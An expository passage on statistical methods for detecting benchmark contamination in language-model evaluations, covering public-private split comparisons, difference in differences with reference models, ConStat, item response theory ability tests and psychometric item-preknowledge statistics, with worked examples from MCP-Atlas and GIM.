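### Matching on a noisy measurement

A benchmark owner who writes a private set later may try to match its difficulty to the public set's by measuring candidate items and keeping those that fit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this selection can itself make the two sets differ in difficulty.

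Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-v2 by repeating the procedure used to create the test set for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify the object in a photo. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. To keep the two sets comparable, the team matched them on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that a photo shows the object in its label. Photos with a high selection frequency tend to be easier for models. About ten workers judged each photo, so each measurement of selection frequency was noisy.

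Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. To find fair coins that match the rigged ones, someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one in 1,024 passes. These coins have the same recorded flips as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

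The candidate photos for ImageNet-v2 came from a pool with generally lower selection frequencies than ImageNet, so a candidate with a high measured frequency was more likely than an ImageNet photo to have scored high by luck. In a simple model of this process, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per photo, and α and β describe the shape of the pool's frequency distribution. With α = β = 2, the share that looks like the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

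Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each photo. The average selection frequency, originally measured as 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2, was now 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new set went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. When they repeated the matching with the original data but used five workers per photo instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected under their explanation. Correcting for the bias reduced the estimated drop from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 3.6 (± 1.5), so most of the apparent loss of accuracy came from the new photos being harder.

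The bias can go in either direction. Items that an owner selects from a harder pool will be harder than they look, which can create a gap without any exposure. Items from an easier pool will be easier than they look, which can hide a gap. The owner can detect the problem by using one set of measurements to choose the items and a fresh set to check them. Splitting a single pool so that the measured difficulty balances does not cause this bias, because luck affects both halves alike. (The next section covers statistical corrections for difficulty.)

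### Private items that do not stay private

To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies that run them, which could log the questions. They believed that these companies do not typically train on such data, but they kept back a few extra problems that had passed all quality checks as a precaution. Since 1,375 problems passed and 1,205 went into GSM1k, they kept back at most 170. At 75% accuracy, the minimum detectable gap between sets of 1,205 and 170 problems is about 10 points, so comparing them would reveal only a severe leak.

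Scores can leak information even if nobody outside sees the questions. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a system to a private set of 100 tasks, and every version has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the best of 20 independent scores averages about 59%. If the team keeps the best-scoring version, its private score will be about 9 points too high on average, because the team chose it for a score that was high by luck.

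About 10,000 scores have been reported on ARC-AGI's 100 private tasks, which Chollet and colleagues call a significant risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems all had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would be expected to score about 69% on those tasks. Real entries are often small variations on each other, which makes the effect smaller, and the ARC report does not measure it. In the second version of the benchmark, the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private set is used for scores during a competition and the private set only for the final results.

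In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) propose strict rules for private test sets in image-analysis software contests. The rules require the owner never to publish the items or statistics about them, to use them only to estimate performance, and to leave them in the sole custody of an independent evaluator. Cioppa and colleagues warn that even then, each reported score makes the set a little less private.

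A field can also overfit without anyone cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that suit it survive. If those techniques also suit the private split, scores rise on both splits.

In the running example, the model solves 74% of public items and 66% of private ones. Suppose that exposure to the public items accounts for the whole 8-point gap. If a leak of private items raises the private score to 68%, the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.04. At 70% it is 0.16, and the gap is no longer significant. At 74% there is no gap, although both scores are 8 points too high. An equivalence test with enough items would correctly find the two accuracies equivalent, but this result would not rule out inflation in the public score, because equal scores can come from a clean model or from one that has learned from both splits.

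### What a benchmark's owner can document

An outside analyst can't check the three conditions from two scores, and published documents are often little help. Angulo and colleagues found none that addressed all five of their routes of contamination. They add that nobody can certify a benchmark as clean for good when it comes out, because some contamination arises only in a particular evaluation run. The party that publishes a score is therefore best placed to disclose it. But an owner can still provide much of what an analyst needs without revealing any private items:

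- How the owner assigned items to the splits, including whether the draw was random, whether it was separate for each subject area, and whether it moved single items or whole clusters.
- The cluster of every public item, and the number and sizes of the private clusters.
- For a private set written later, where the items came from, how many candidates the owner dropped at each stage and why, and a comparison of difficulty that uses fresh measurements.
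- Which companies have received the private items, when, and on what terms.
- How many scores the owner has reported on the private split.

Shihab and colleagues recommend recording each item's source document and any near-duplicates, because treating related items as independent overstates the analysis's power. *Measuring what Matters* advises benchmark owners to maintain a held-out set, test for contamination, and check whether the benchmark's source material appears in common training data.

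The most useful step is to draw the random reserve of items that *Excess Separability* recommends, which the benchmark's owner has to do before publishing any items. The owner can release the reserve separately or only to people who agree not to redistribute it. Anyone who later compares the reserve with the published items can then rely on the random draw. The draw takes almost no effort, but the owner should draw whole clusters.

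The reserve also has to be large enough. An owner with 2,500 independent items who reserves 500 of them gets a minimum detectable gap of 6.4 points at 70% accuracy. The owner could also use half the reserve for routine scoring and keep the other half sealed until they have reason to suspect a leak. If the model scores higher on the used half than on the sealed half, the private items may have leaked. But with 250 items in each half, the minimum detectable gap is 11.5 points, so an owner who expects to use the private split for years should reserve more.

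## Correcting for difficulty with reference models

A gap caused by harder private items looks like one caused by exposure, but items that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. If ten models that nobody suspects of exposure all score about 8 points lower on the private split, difficulty alone can explain an 8-point gap in an eleventh model.

The 28 models tested on *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy with 30 public and 112 held-out items, scored 3.8 points lower on the public items on average, and only 7 of them scored higher there. The public items were harder for these models, so a new model that scored the same on both splits would be doing about 4 points better on the public items than expected.

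The bootstrap interval for the 3.8 points runs from 1.5 to 6.3, but it comes from resampling the models, so it doesn't account for the choice of items. If the share of models that solve an item has a standard deviation of 0.3 across items, random sets of 30 and 112 items typically differ in difficulty by about 6 points, so the public items may be harder just by chance. This doesn't affect the correction, which depends only on how hard these particular items are.

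### Difference in differences

The simplest correction subtracts the average gap of the reference models from the gap of the model under test, called the target:

difference in differences = target's gap − average gap of the reference models

Economists use the same calculation to study a policy, comparing the change in a place that adopted it with the change in places that didn't.

Suppose ten reference models in the running example average 72% on the public split and 67% on the private one. Their average gap is 5 points, so the target's 8-point gap is 3 points larger, and this is the difference in differences.

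An analyst with only the published scores can compare the target's gap with the spread of the reference gaps. If the ten reference gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test statistic is 3 / (2 × √(1 + 1/10)), or about 1.4. A t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.19.

In AusClinBench, the bootstrap interval implies that the 28 gaps have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, roughly what chance alone would produce with only 30 public items. A new model would need a gap of about +9 points to stand out from the others.

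### The item-level test

With the results on each item, an analyst can run a more precise test:

1. Run the target and the reference models on all items in both splits, with the same settings and grader.
2. For each item, calculate the average score of the reference models.
3. Subtract that average from the target's score on the item. The result is the item's residual.
4. Run a two-sample test on the residuals, public against private.

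The difference between the average residuals of the two splits is the difference in differences. The following example has six public items, six private items and four reference models:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Public: reference models | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Public: residual | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.08 |
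| Private: target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Private: reference models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Private: residual | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.08 |

The target's gap is 50 points and the reference models' gap is 33 points, which leaves 17 points. The correction also reduces the standard error, from 27 points for the target's own scores to 19 points for the residuals. There are 924 ways to split the 12 items into two halves. For the target's scores, 224 of these splits (24%) give a gap of at least 50 points in either direction. For the residuals, 470 (51%) give a gap of at least 17 points. Most of the original gap was due to harder private items, and chance could easily account for the rest.

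Subtracting the reference models' average score on each item from the target's score removes shared difficulty, because a hard item lowers both the target's expected score and the reference average. For example, an item that every model misses has a residual of zero in either split.

If the benchmark's owner split the items at random, Fisher's test on the target's own scores is already valid, and reference models mainly reduce the standard error. If the split was not random, the correction also removes a bias that Fisher's test can't detect.

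### How much the standard error shrinks

The variance of a residual depends on how often the models agree. If the target and the m reference models all have accuracy p, and the results of any two of them have a correlation of r, then:

variance of a residual = p(1 − p) × (1 − r) × (1 + 1/m)

The factor (1 − r) reflects the variance removed by shared difficulty, and (1 + 1/m) reflects the variance added by estimating that difficulty from only m models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

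For 500 public and 500 private items at 70% accuracy, the standard error without reference models is 2.9 points. With them it becomes:

| Reference models | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

A single reference model can make the test less precise, because its random successes and failures add noise. At a correlation of 0.3, it takes at least three models to reduce the standard error. Ten models give most of the benefit, and beyond that, choosing models that resemble the target helps more than adding models.

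In the running example, ten reference models with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the minimum detectable gap from 8.1 to 6.0 points. If their average gap is 5 points, the difference in differences is 3 points, with a z of 1.4, a p-value of 0.16 and a 95% interval from −1.2 to 7.2. If their average gap is 1 point, the difference in differences is 7 points and the p-value is 0.001, which is stronger evidence than the original p-value of 0.006 even though the estimate is smaller.

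### Bootstrapping items and reference models

The two-sample test treats the reference models as fixed, so it measures whether the target is unusual compared with those ten models. Another ten models might have a different average gap. A bootstrap can include both sources of uncertainty:

1. Draw 500 public items and 500 private items with replacement, keeping all models' results on each drawn item together.
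2. Draw ten reference models with replacement from the original ten.
3. Calculate the difference in differences.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 95% interval from the percentiles of the results.

If the items come in clusters, the first step should draw whole clusters. Leaving out the second step matters most when the reference models disagree about which split is harder.

### MCP-Atlas

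Although Bandi and colleagues split the MCP-Atlas tasks at random, 19 of their 20 models scored higher on the public half. The average gaps differ by provider:

| Provider | Models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 8.4 points |
| Google | 4 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 4.8 |
| Open-source models | 3 | 3.8 |

Weighted by the number of models, the average is 5.9 points. The remaining model, Meta's Muse Spark, can only move the overall average to between 5.6 and 6.1.

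A random split typically produces a larger shared shift when tasks differ more in difficulty. If the share of models that pass a task has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, the shift has a standard error of 0.3 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or 1.9 points. A shift of 5.9 points is 3.1 standard errors from zero, and a shift at least this large happens by chance in about one in 500 random splits.

The 0.3 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. At MCP-Atlas's average pass rate of 65%, correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between models imply a standard deviation of 0.26 to 0.40, so the standard error would be 1.7 to 2.5 points. Even if all 20 models passed exactly the same tasks, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and a shift of 5.9 points would have a p-value of about 0.05. Luck may have contributed, but it probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

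Exposure doesn't explain it well either, because several of the models are older than the public tasks. Scale AI introduced its MCP-Atlas benchmark in September 2025 and published the 500 tasks later. They were out by 31 January 2026, when Bandi and colleagues announced the public subset in the first version of their paper. Scale AI's announcement already includes scores for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and o3 Pro came out before Claude Opus 4.5. At least six of the 20 models therefore could not have trained on the published tasks.

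Two of the six, o3 Pro and GPT-5.1, are from OpenAI, the provider with the largest gaps. OpenAI's six gaps range from 7.0 to 9.6 points, so both have gaps of at least 7 points without exposure to the published tasks. If exposure had caused the gaps of OpenAI's newer models, those gaps should be clearly larger than the two older models' gaps, but none is more than 2.6 points larger than either. With only two reference models and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so there is no good evidence that the newer models benefited from exposure.

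The other possibility is that the halves differ in a way the random split doesn't account for. For example, if the makers corrected errors in more public tasks than private ones, every model would score higher on the public half. Bandi and colleagues describe the public tasks as closely following the distribution of the full benchmark, but two halves can have the same mix of subjects and tools and still differ in the quality of their answer keys. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, but it would account for gaps in models older than the release.

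The provider differences are harder to explain. Models from one company may be good at similar tasks, and the public half may contain more of the tasks that suit OpenAI's models. In that case, reference models from other companies correct only for the difficulty that all models share, and older models from the same company are a better comparison.

The model with the largest gap, 9.6 points, had a p-value of at most about 0.003 based on its own scores alone. The other 18 models in the table have an average gap of 5.7 points, so its gap is 3.9 points larger than their average. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-value rises to between 0.05 and 0.09, depending on the model's accuracy, before correcting for having picked the largest of 20 gaps.

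The residual test would be more conclusive than these averages. Bandi and colleagues release files of model responses and scores. If the files include the private tasks, anyone can use the six older models as reference models and test each of the others.

### ConStat

Difference in differences assumes that harder private items cost every model the same number of points. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, introduced a test that instead learns from reference models how scores on one set of items translate into scores on another. They define contamination by its effect: a model is contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict. For a public-private comparison, the private split is the reference benchmark. The test has five steps:

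1. Score the reference models on both benchmarks, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately, and pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. This is the hardness correction function.
4. Use the curve to convert the target's score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original one. The actual score minus the expected score is the estimated inflation.
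5. Resample both the items and the reference models, and repeat the calculation to get a p-value.

The paper illustrates this with a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve converts that to an expected 37% on the original benchmark, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the two scores directly would give only 12 points, which understates the inflation because the original benchmark is much harder.

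Dekoninck and colleagues checked ConStat's design choices in simulations of uncontaminated models. When the two benchmarks differed in difficulty, comparing scores directly gave far too many false positives. A test that adjusted only for the average and spread of the reference scores failed when the relationship between the benchmarks was curved. Without sorting, noise in the reference models distorted the p-values, and without resampling the models, the p-values tended to be close to 0 or 1. ConStat's p-values stayed reliable in all scenarios.

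#### Validation

To find out whether the test detects real contamination, the researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, on benchmark data in many ways. Excluding nine failed runs left 61 models, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on rephrased versions.

With rephrased questions as the reference benchmark, ConStat detected score inflation in 89.1% of the 46 models. With newly generated questions of the same type, it detected inflation in 98.4% of all 61, missing only a Phi-2 model whose true inflation was about 6 points. The best competing method detected 85% and 71%, even though the researchers had tuned it on data that a real auditor wouldn't have.

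Each model trained on only half of a benchmark's questions, so the researchers could measure the true inflation by comparing its accuracy on the two halves. ConStat's estimates matched these measurements closely (r² = 0.94). They tended to be too high only when a model reached 100% on the questions it had trained on, because the true effect could not grow further.

The choice of reference items mattered more than the statistics for models trained on rephrased questions. One Llama-2 model gained about 50 points on GSM8K this way. The estimate of this gain was 56 points with new questions as the reference, but −7 points with rephrased questions, because the model was good at those too.

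#### Findings and criticisms

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested each of the 20 reference models against the other 19. None did significantly worse on rephrased questions. With newly generated questions, they found five cases of significant inflation, between 3 and 8 points. Mistral-7B scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from the other models, and Llama-3-70B about 8 points higher on ARC-Challenge. The top three 7B models on a popular leaderboard in May 2024 each scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K.

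Some results with a different benchmark as the reference are less convincing. Phi-2's estimated inflation on GSM8K was 39 points relative to MathQA, another set of maths problems. But models can reason before answering GSM8K questions, while MathQA required a single-token choice between options. Phi-2 had trained heavily on reasoning, so the 39 points probably reflect the answer format. Answer format would also affect the gap between a public split of open questions and a private split of multiple-choice ones.

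*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, lists two limitations of ConStat: it needs a defensible reference, and its evidence is statistical rather than causal. A significant result means that the target model scored higher than the reference models' scores would predict, which could be due to exposure, training on similar problems or a format that suits the model.

Later work has used a simpler version, a difference in differences with a single reference model. According to *CleanScore*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed ConStat's released results for 47 public models and 74 Llama-2-7B models with known contamination. They subtracted each model's accuracy on paraphrased questions from its accuracy on the originals, then subtracted the same gap for a clean base model. Leaking the test set raised this corrected gap by 18.7 points, while training on the legitimate training split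 lowered it by only 1.2. Leaking paraphrases of the test questions lowered it by 9.1 points, since those models did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Leaking private items likewise lowers a target's corrected gap.

### When the reference models are exposed too

Difference in differences measures the target's exposure relative to that of the reference models. If exposure adds 8 points to the target's gap and 4 points to the average reference model's, the estimate is 4 points. If it adds 8 points to every model's gap, the estimate is zero. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that exposed reference models only make their test more conservative. This is true for false positives, but finding no difference doesn't show that the target wasn't exposed.

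Testing each reference model against the others, as ConStat does, identifies those more exposed than the rest. Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral-7B for this reason but kept Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-70B, which they thought were probably contaminated, to avoid raising the false-positive rate. The method cannot find exposure that all the models share. *Excess Separability*, which uses a reference panel to match items on difficulty, calls the panel's cleanness "the assumption under audit, applied one level up".

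*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has recent examples of both situations. It reports the ordinary scores of four base models, which have had no instruction training, and their scores under an "Anti-Hack" condition that reveals how much a score rests on leaked examples. The differences in points are:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
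| GSM8K | 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 74.0 |
| WinoGrande | 10.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE-5.5-Flash lost 74 points and the other three lost an average of 2.6, so the problem is obvious from the 71-point difference in differences. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, all four lost about 10 points, and testing ERNIE-5.5-Flash against the other three would find a difference of only 2 points. From these scores alone, an analyst can't tell whether all four models relied on leaked examples or the condition made the questions harder for everyone. Base models used to be a natural choice of clean reference, but these results make that choice less safe.

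The best evidence that a reference model is clean is that it finished training before the public items came out. Such a model can't have learned from them unless they were adapted from older material. A benchmark's owner can create a group of these models by testing a range of models before publishing anything and keeping the item-level results. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, reports a baseline of this kind, in which 13 models score nearly the same on the released validation split as on the held-out test split, with differences of at most 0.16 points on the benchmark's scale. *NitiBench+* plans to treat a new model as having seen the validation split if it scores far higher there than on the test split. Such a gap would be a strong warning sign, though new models can also differ from old ones in ways unrelated to exposure.

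A contaminated target can still produce a non-significant result for at least two reasons. The clean reference may be invalid, or the audit may be too small to detect the exposure. Shihab and colleagues distinguish these two failures and point out that studies usually report them together. A larger benchmark helps detect exposure but doesn't fix an invalid reference.

### When the models differ in skill

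The same difference in difficulty costs a strong model fewer points than an average one. Suppose the private items are harder in a way that cuts every model's odds of solving an item by a third. A model that solves 60% of the public items has odds of 3 to 2, which fall to 1 to 1, so it solves 50% of the private ones. Models at other levels lose different amounts:

| Public accuracy | Private accuracy | Points lost |
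|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.7% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 72.7% | 7.3 |
| 60% | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| 40% | 30.8% | 9.2 |

None of these models has been exposed. But if the target is the 60% model and the reference models are at 95%, the difference in differences is 7.7 points, which looks like exposure. If the target is the 95% model and the reference models are at 60%, it is −7.7 points, so the target could have gained more than 7 points from exposure without showing a positive difference. Adding items doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias the same.

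Economists call this the problem of functional form. Their version of the method assumes "parallel trends", which here means that without exposure, the target's gap would equal the average reference gap. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, explains that if this holds for an outcome in ordinary units, it generally fails for the outcome's logarithm, and vice versa. The main exception is random assignment. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the choice of scale is harmless only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average.

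For a random split, the problem is usually small because the splits differ little in difficulty. MCP-Atlas has an unusually large shared shift of 5.9 points. If that shift changed every model's odds of passing by the same factor, a model with an overall pass rate of 82% would have a gap of about 4 points, and one at 50% would have a gap of about 6.5. The actual gaps range from −0.8 to +9.6 and don't follow the overall pass rate, so differences in skill explain little of their spread.

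One way to avoid the problem is to compare ranks. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues) defines a "rugged score" for the difference between public and private benchmarks, calculated from either accuracies or ranks. For a single pair of benchmarks, the accuracy version is twice the gap divided by the sum of the two scores, so 74% and 66% give 0.11. This version does not correct for difficulty, since a harder private benchmark raises every model's rugged score. The rank version is unaffected when a benchmark is harder for all models, because their order stays the same. But ranks depend on which other models are compared, and one exposed model that moves up pushes others down. The rugged score also has no standard error, so an analyst would need to bootstrap it.

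A more direct solution is to choose reference models with accuracies close to the target's. ConStat's curve can partly make up for the lack of close matches if the reference models cover the target's range, but beyond the best reference model the curve is a guess. Ability scales, which the next section covers, express difficulty in units meant to be the same for every model.

The two requirements for reference models often conflict. The models most certain to be clean are the oldest, and on an old benchmark they may be far weaker than the target. In the GSM1k study, for example, GPT-2 predated GSM8K but was too weak to be informative. An analyst who tests a current model on a benchmark as old as GSM8K has to choose between weak reference models that are known to be clean and strong ones that may not be.

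## Comparing ability estimates instead of accuracies

If the private items are harder, a model with 60% accuracy loses more points than a model with 95% accuracy, which biases comparisons made in accuracy points. Exam boards usually use item response theory (IRT) to compare candidates who sat different papers. IRT places test takers' abilities and items' difficulties on one scale and calculates the chance of a correct answer from the difference between the two.

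### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

For right-or-wrong items, the formula is

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. At a discrimination of 1, a model one logit above an item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time.

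Two models half a logit apart can be almost level on one set of items and far apart on another. With a discrimination of 1:

| Item | Difficulty | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 0.5 | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −4 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 points |
| Easy | −2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 |
| Medium | 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| Hard | 2 | 11.9% | 18.2% | 6.3 |

If the medium item had a discrimination of 2, the gap would be 23.1 points, and at 0.5 it would be 6.2. An item with a wrong answer key tends to get a low discrimination, because strong models do no better on it than weak ones, so it has little influence on the ability estimate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) gives this as one possible advantage over accuracy, which counts every item equally. For multiple-choice items, some versions of the formula add a guessing parameter, because a model that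 guesses at random among four options still solves about 25% of items. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab lists this parameter alongside difficulty and discrimination.

The private items in the previous section, which cut every model's odds of a correct answer by a third, are 0.41 logits harder than the public items, whatever the model's accuracy. ConStat estimates this kind of relationship from reference models, whereas IRT assumes its shape in advance.

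### The test

To test one model on two splits, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of all items, public and private together, from the answers of reference models.
2. Hold those values fixed.
3. Estimate the target's ability twice, once from its public answers and once from its private answers.
4. Divide the difference by its standard error: z = (θ_public − θ_private) / √( SE_public² + SE_private² ).

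If all items have a discrimination of 1, the ability estimate is the value at which the expected number of solved items equals the actual number. Its standard error is 1 / √( sum of P(1 − P) ), where P is the model's estimated probability of solving each item.

Suppose that every item in the running example has a difficulty of 0. The public accuracy of 74% then gives an ability of 1.05 with a standard error of 0.10, and the private accuracy of 66% gives 0.66 with a standard error of 0.09. The difference is 0.38 logits and z is 2.75, almost the same as the 2.76 from the two-proportion z-test, so IRT adds almost nothing when the splits are equally hard. If the reference models show that the private items are 0.2 logits harder, the private ability rises to 0.86, z falls to 1.3 and the p-value is 0.19. If the private items are 0.38 logits harder, the difference disappears.

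Items that the model nearly always solves provide little information about its ability. An item it solves 95% of the time adds about 0.05 to the sum under the square root, compared with 0.25 for an item it solves half the time. On a nearly saturated benchmark, ability estimates are therefore imprecise even when the accuracies look precise.

### Leaked questions in exams

Examiners use the same comparison to detect item preknowledge, meaning that a candidate saw some questions in advance. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* notes that many detection methods essentially compare a candidate's estimated ability on secure items with the estimate from suspicious ones. It suggests retesting candidates whose two estimates differ significantly.

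The psychometrician Sandip Sinharay developed a version based on the likelihood ratio. The analyst finds the single ability that makes all the candidate's answers most probable, then finds a separate ability for each set of items. Two abilities always fit at least as well as one, and the statistic measures how much better they fit. The analyst takes its square root, with a plus sign when the estimated ability is higher on the leaked set and a minus sign when it is lower. If the candidate's true ability is the same on both sets, this signed square root roughly follows a standard normal distribution. In the running example with equally hard items, it is 2.76.

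*Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test* describes two such statistics, which also work for partial credit and for tests that adapt to the candidate. In *Which Statistic Should Be Used to Detect Item Preknowledge* (2017), Sinharay compared the likelihood ratio with an earlier statistic by Belov, which had outperformed seven others on average. The two had very similar false-alarm rates and power, but only the likelihood ratio has a known distribution for honest candidates, which makes it easier to set a significance threshold. A normal approximation can be inaccurate when one set has few items. *Higher-Order Asymptotics and Its Application* (Sinharay and Jensen, 2019) applies more refined approximations to the problem.

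A public-private comparison is in one respect an easy case of this problem, because the analyst already knows which items are secure. But an exam board may have thousands of candidates, most of them honest, while a benchmark may have only a few dozen models. Item difficulties estimated from so few models are noisy, and a test that treats them as exact understates its standard error. *Detecting Compromised Items Using Information From Secure Items* (Wang and Liu, 2020) presents a test for leaked items rather than cheating candidates, with a standard error that allows for sampling error in the estimates.

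### GIM's clean models

The GIM benchmark allows a rare check of the ability test. Patel and colleagues ran 22 models at one or more thinking levels each, 47 configurations in total, on its 615 public and 205 private problems. All the problems were still secret at the time, so any configuration the test flags is a false alarm.

GIM gives partial credit, so its version of IRT works with the logit of each score instead of the chance of success:

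logit of score = a(θ − b) + γ + error

Five AI judges grade every answer, and γ is the leniency of the judge. Each score implies an ability, (logit of score − γ) / a + b, and the model's estimate is the average of these, weighted by a². For example, a score of 0.8 from a judge with a leniency of 0.56, on a problem with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.4, implies an ability of 1.09. One score is a very rough guide, because the error has a standard deviation of 2.24 logits, or 1.6 after dividing by the discrimination. The standard error of the estimate is

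SE = 2.24 / √( sum of a² over all scores )

Patel and colleagues estimated the problem parameters once, from both splits together, and then estimated each configuration's ability separately on each split. The public and private ability estimates correlated at 0.97. The median absolute difference between them was 0.13 logits, and the 95th percentile was 0.45.

The correlation between public and private ability estimates is weak evidence that the splits agree for any particular model. It is high mainly because the leaderboard spans more than 3 logits, so strong models score well on both splits. If one configuration's public ability were inflated by half a logit, the correlation would fall by less than 0.01. The difference between a model's two estimates is more informative. A difference of 0.45 logits is about the distance between 9th and 16th place on the leaderboard.

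### Checking the two-standard-error rule

GIM's rule is to review a model when its two ability estimates differ by more than two standard errors. If the standard error is right, this rule should flag about 5% of clean configurations, or about two of the 47.

Most of the leaderboard's 95% intervals extend about 0.05 logits on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of 0.026 on all 820 problems. Assuming that the problems in the two splits have similar discriminations, the formula gives standard errors of 0.029 for the public split and 0.051 for the private one. The standard error of the difference is then 0.059, and the threshold for significance is about 0.12 logits.

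The median difference was 0.13, so the rule would flag about half of the clean configurations. With a standard error of 0.059, the median should have been about 0.04 and the 95th percentile about 0.12, but the observed values were three to four times as large.

In the GIM paper, the median difference is about five times the per-model standard error of 0.026, and the 95th percentile is about 17 times it. With the larger standard error of the private split, the ratios are 2.5 and 9. These numbers contradict an appendix to the paper, which describes the median difference as "well below the typical per-model SE" and the 95th percentile as about one standard error.

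### Five judges, one answer

The standard error is small partly because the formula treats the five judges' scores as independent. The judges grade the same answers, and their scores have an average correlation of 0.92. If the judges agreed perfectly, four of the five scores would add no information, and the true standard error would be √5 (about 2.2) times the reported one.

The scores form a cluster, so the earlier formula for clustered items applies: √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m = 5 and r is the correlation between the judges' errors after removing what ability and difficulty explain. Ability and difficulty explain about 64% of the variance in GIM's scores, so r is roughly (0.92 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.78. This is approximate because the 0.92 is for raw scores and the 64% is for their logits. With this r, the standard error should be about twice as large, which would raise the threshold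 from 0.12 to about 0.24.

The paper's history supports this explanation. Patel and colleagues first published GIM in May 2026, and an earlier version of the paper used a single judge. Going from one judge to five changed the intervals much more than the differences they should describe:

| | One judge | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 95% interval | ±0.13 | ±0.05 |
| Median public-private difference | 0.15 | 0.13 |
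| 95th percentile of the differences | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The intervals became 2.6 times narrower, but the differences hardly shrank. Extra judges can average out grading errors but can't reduce the error from having only 205 private problems.

Correlated judges can't be the only cause, because the differences were also too large with one judge. The implied standard error of the difference was then 0.15, so the median absolute difference should have been about 0.10 and the 95th percentile about 0.30. Both observed values were about 1.5 times as large. One possible cause is that the formula assumes the error is equally large on every problem. A score of 0 or 1 becomes about −6.9 or 6.9 on the logit scale, so a problem that models either solve or miss completely has much larger errors than one with middling scores. Such problems probably also have high discriminations, which would give the noisiest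 scores the most weight.

The judge term γ corrects for differences between judges. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash's grades would put a model's ability about 0.36 logits too high on average, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's would put it about 0.35 too low. An evaluator who used Gemini for public problems and Claude for private ones would create a spurious ability gap of 0.7 logits. The judge term reduces this gap to about 0.1.

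### A threshold from clean models

Patel and colleagues could base a better rule on their 47 clean differences, which show how large a difference can be without exposure. If the differences are roughly normal, the standard error is 0.19 when estimated from the median and 0.23 when estimated from the 95th percentile. Flagging differences above about 0.45 would give a false-alarm rate near 5% and require no assumptions about judges or errors.

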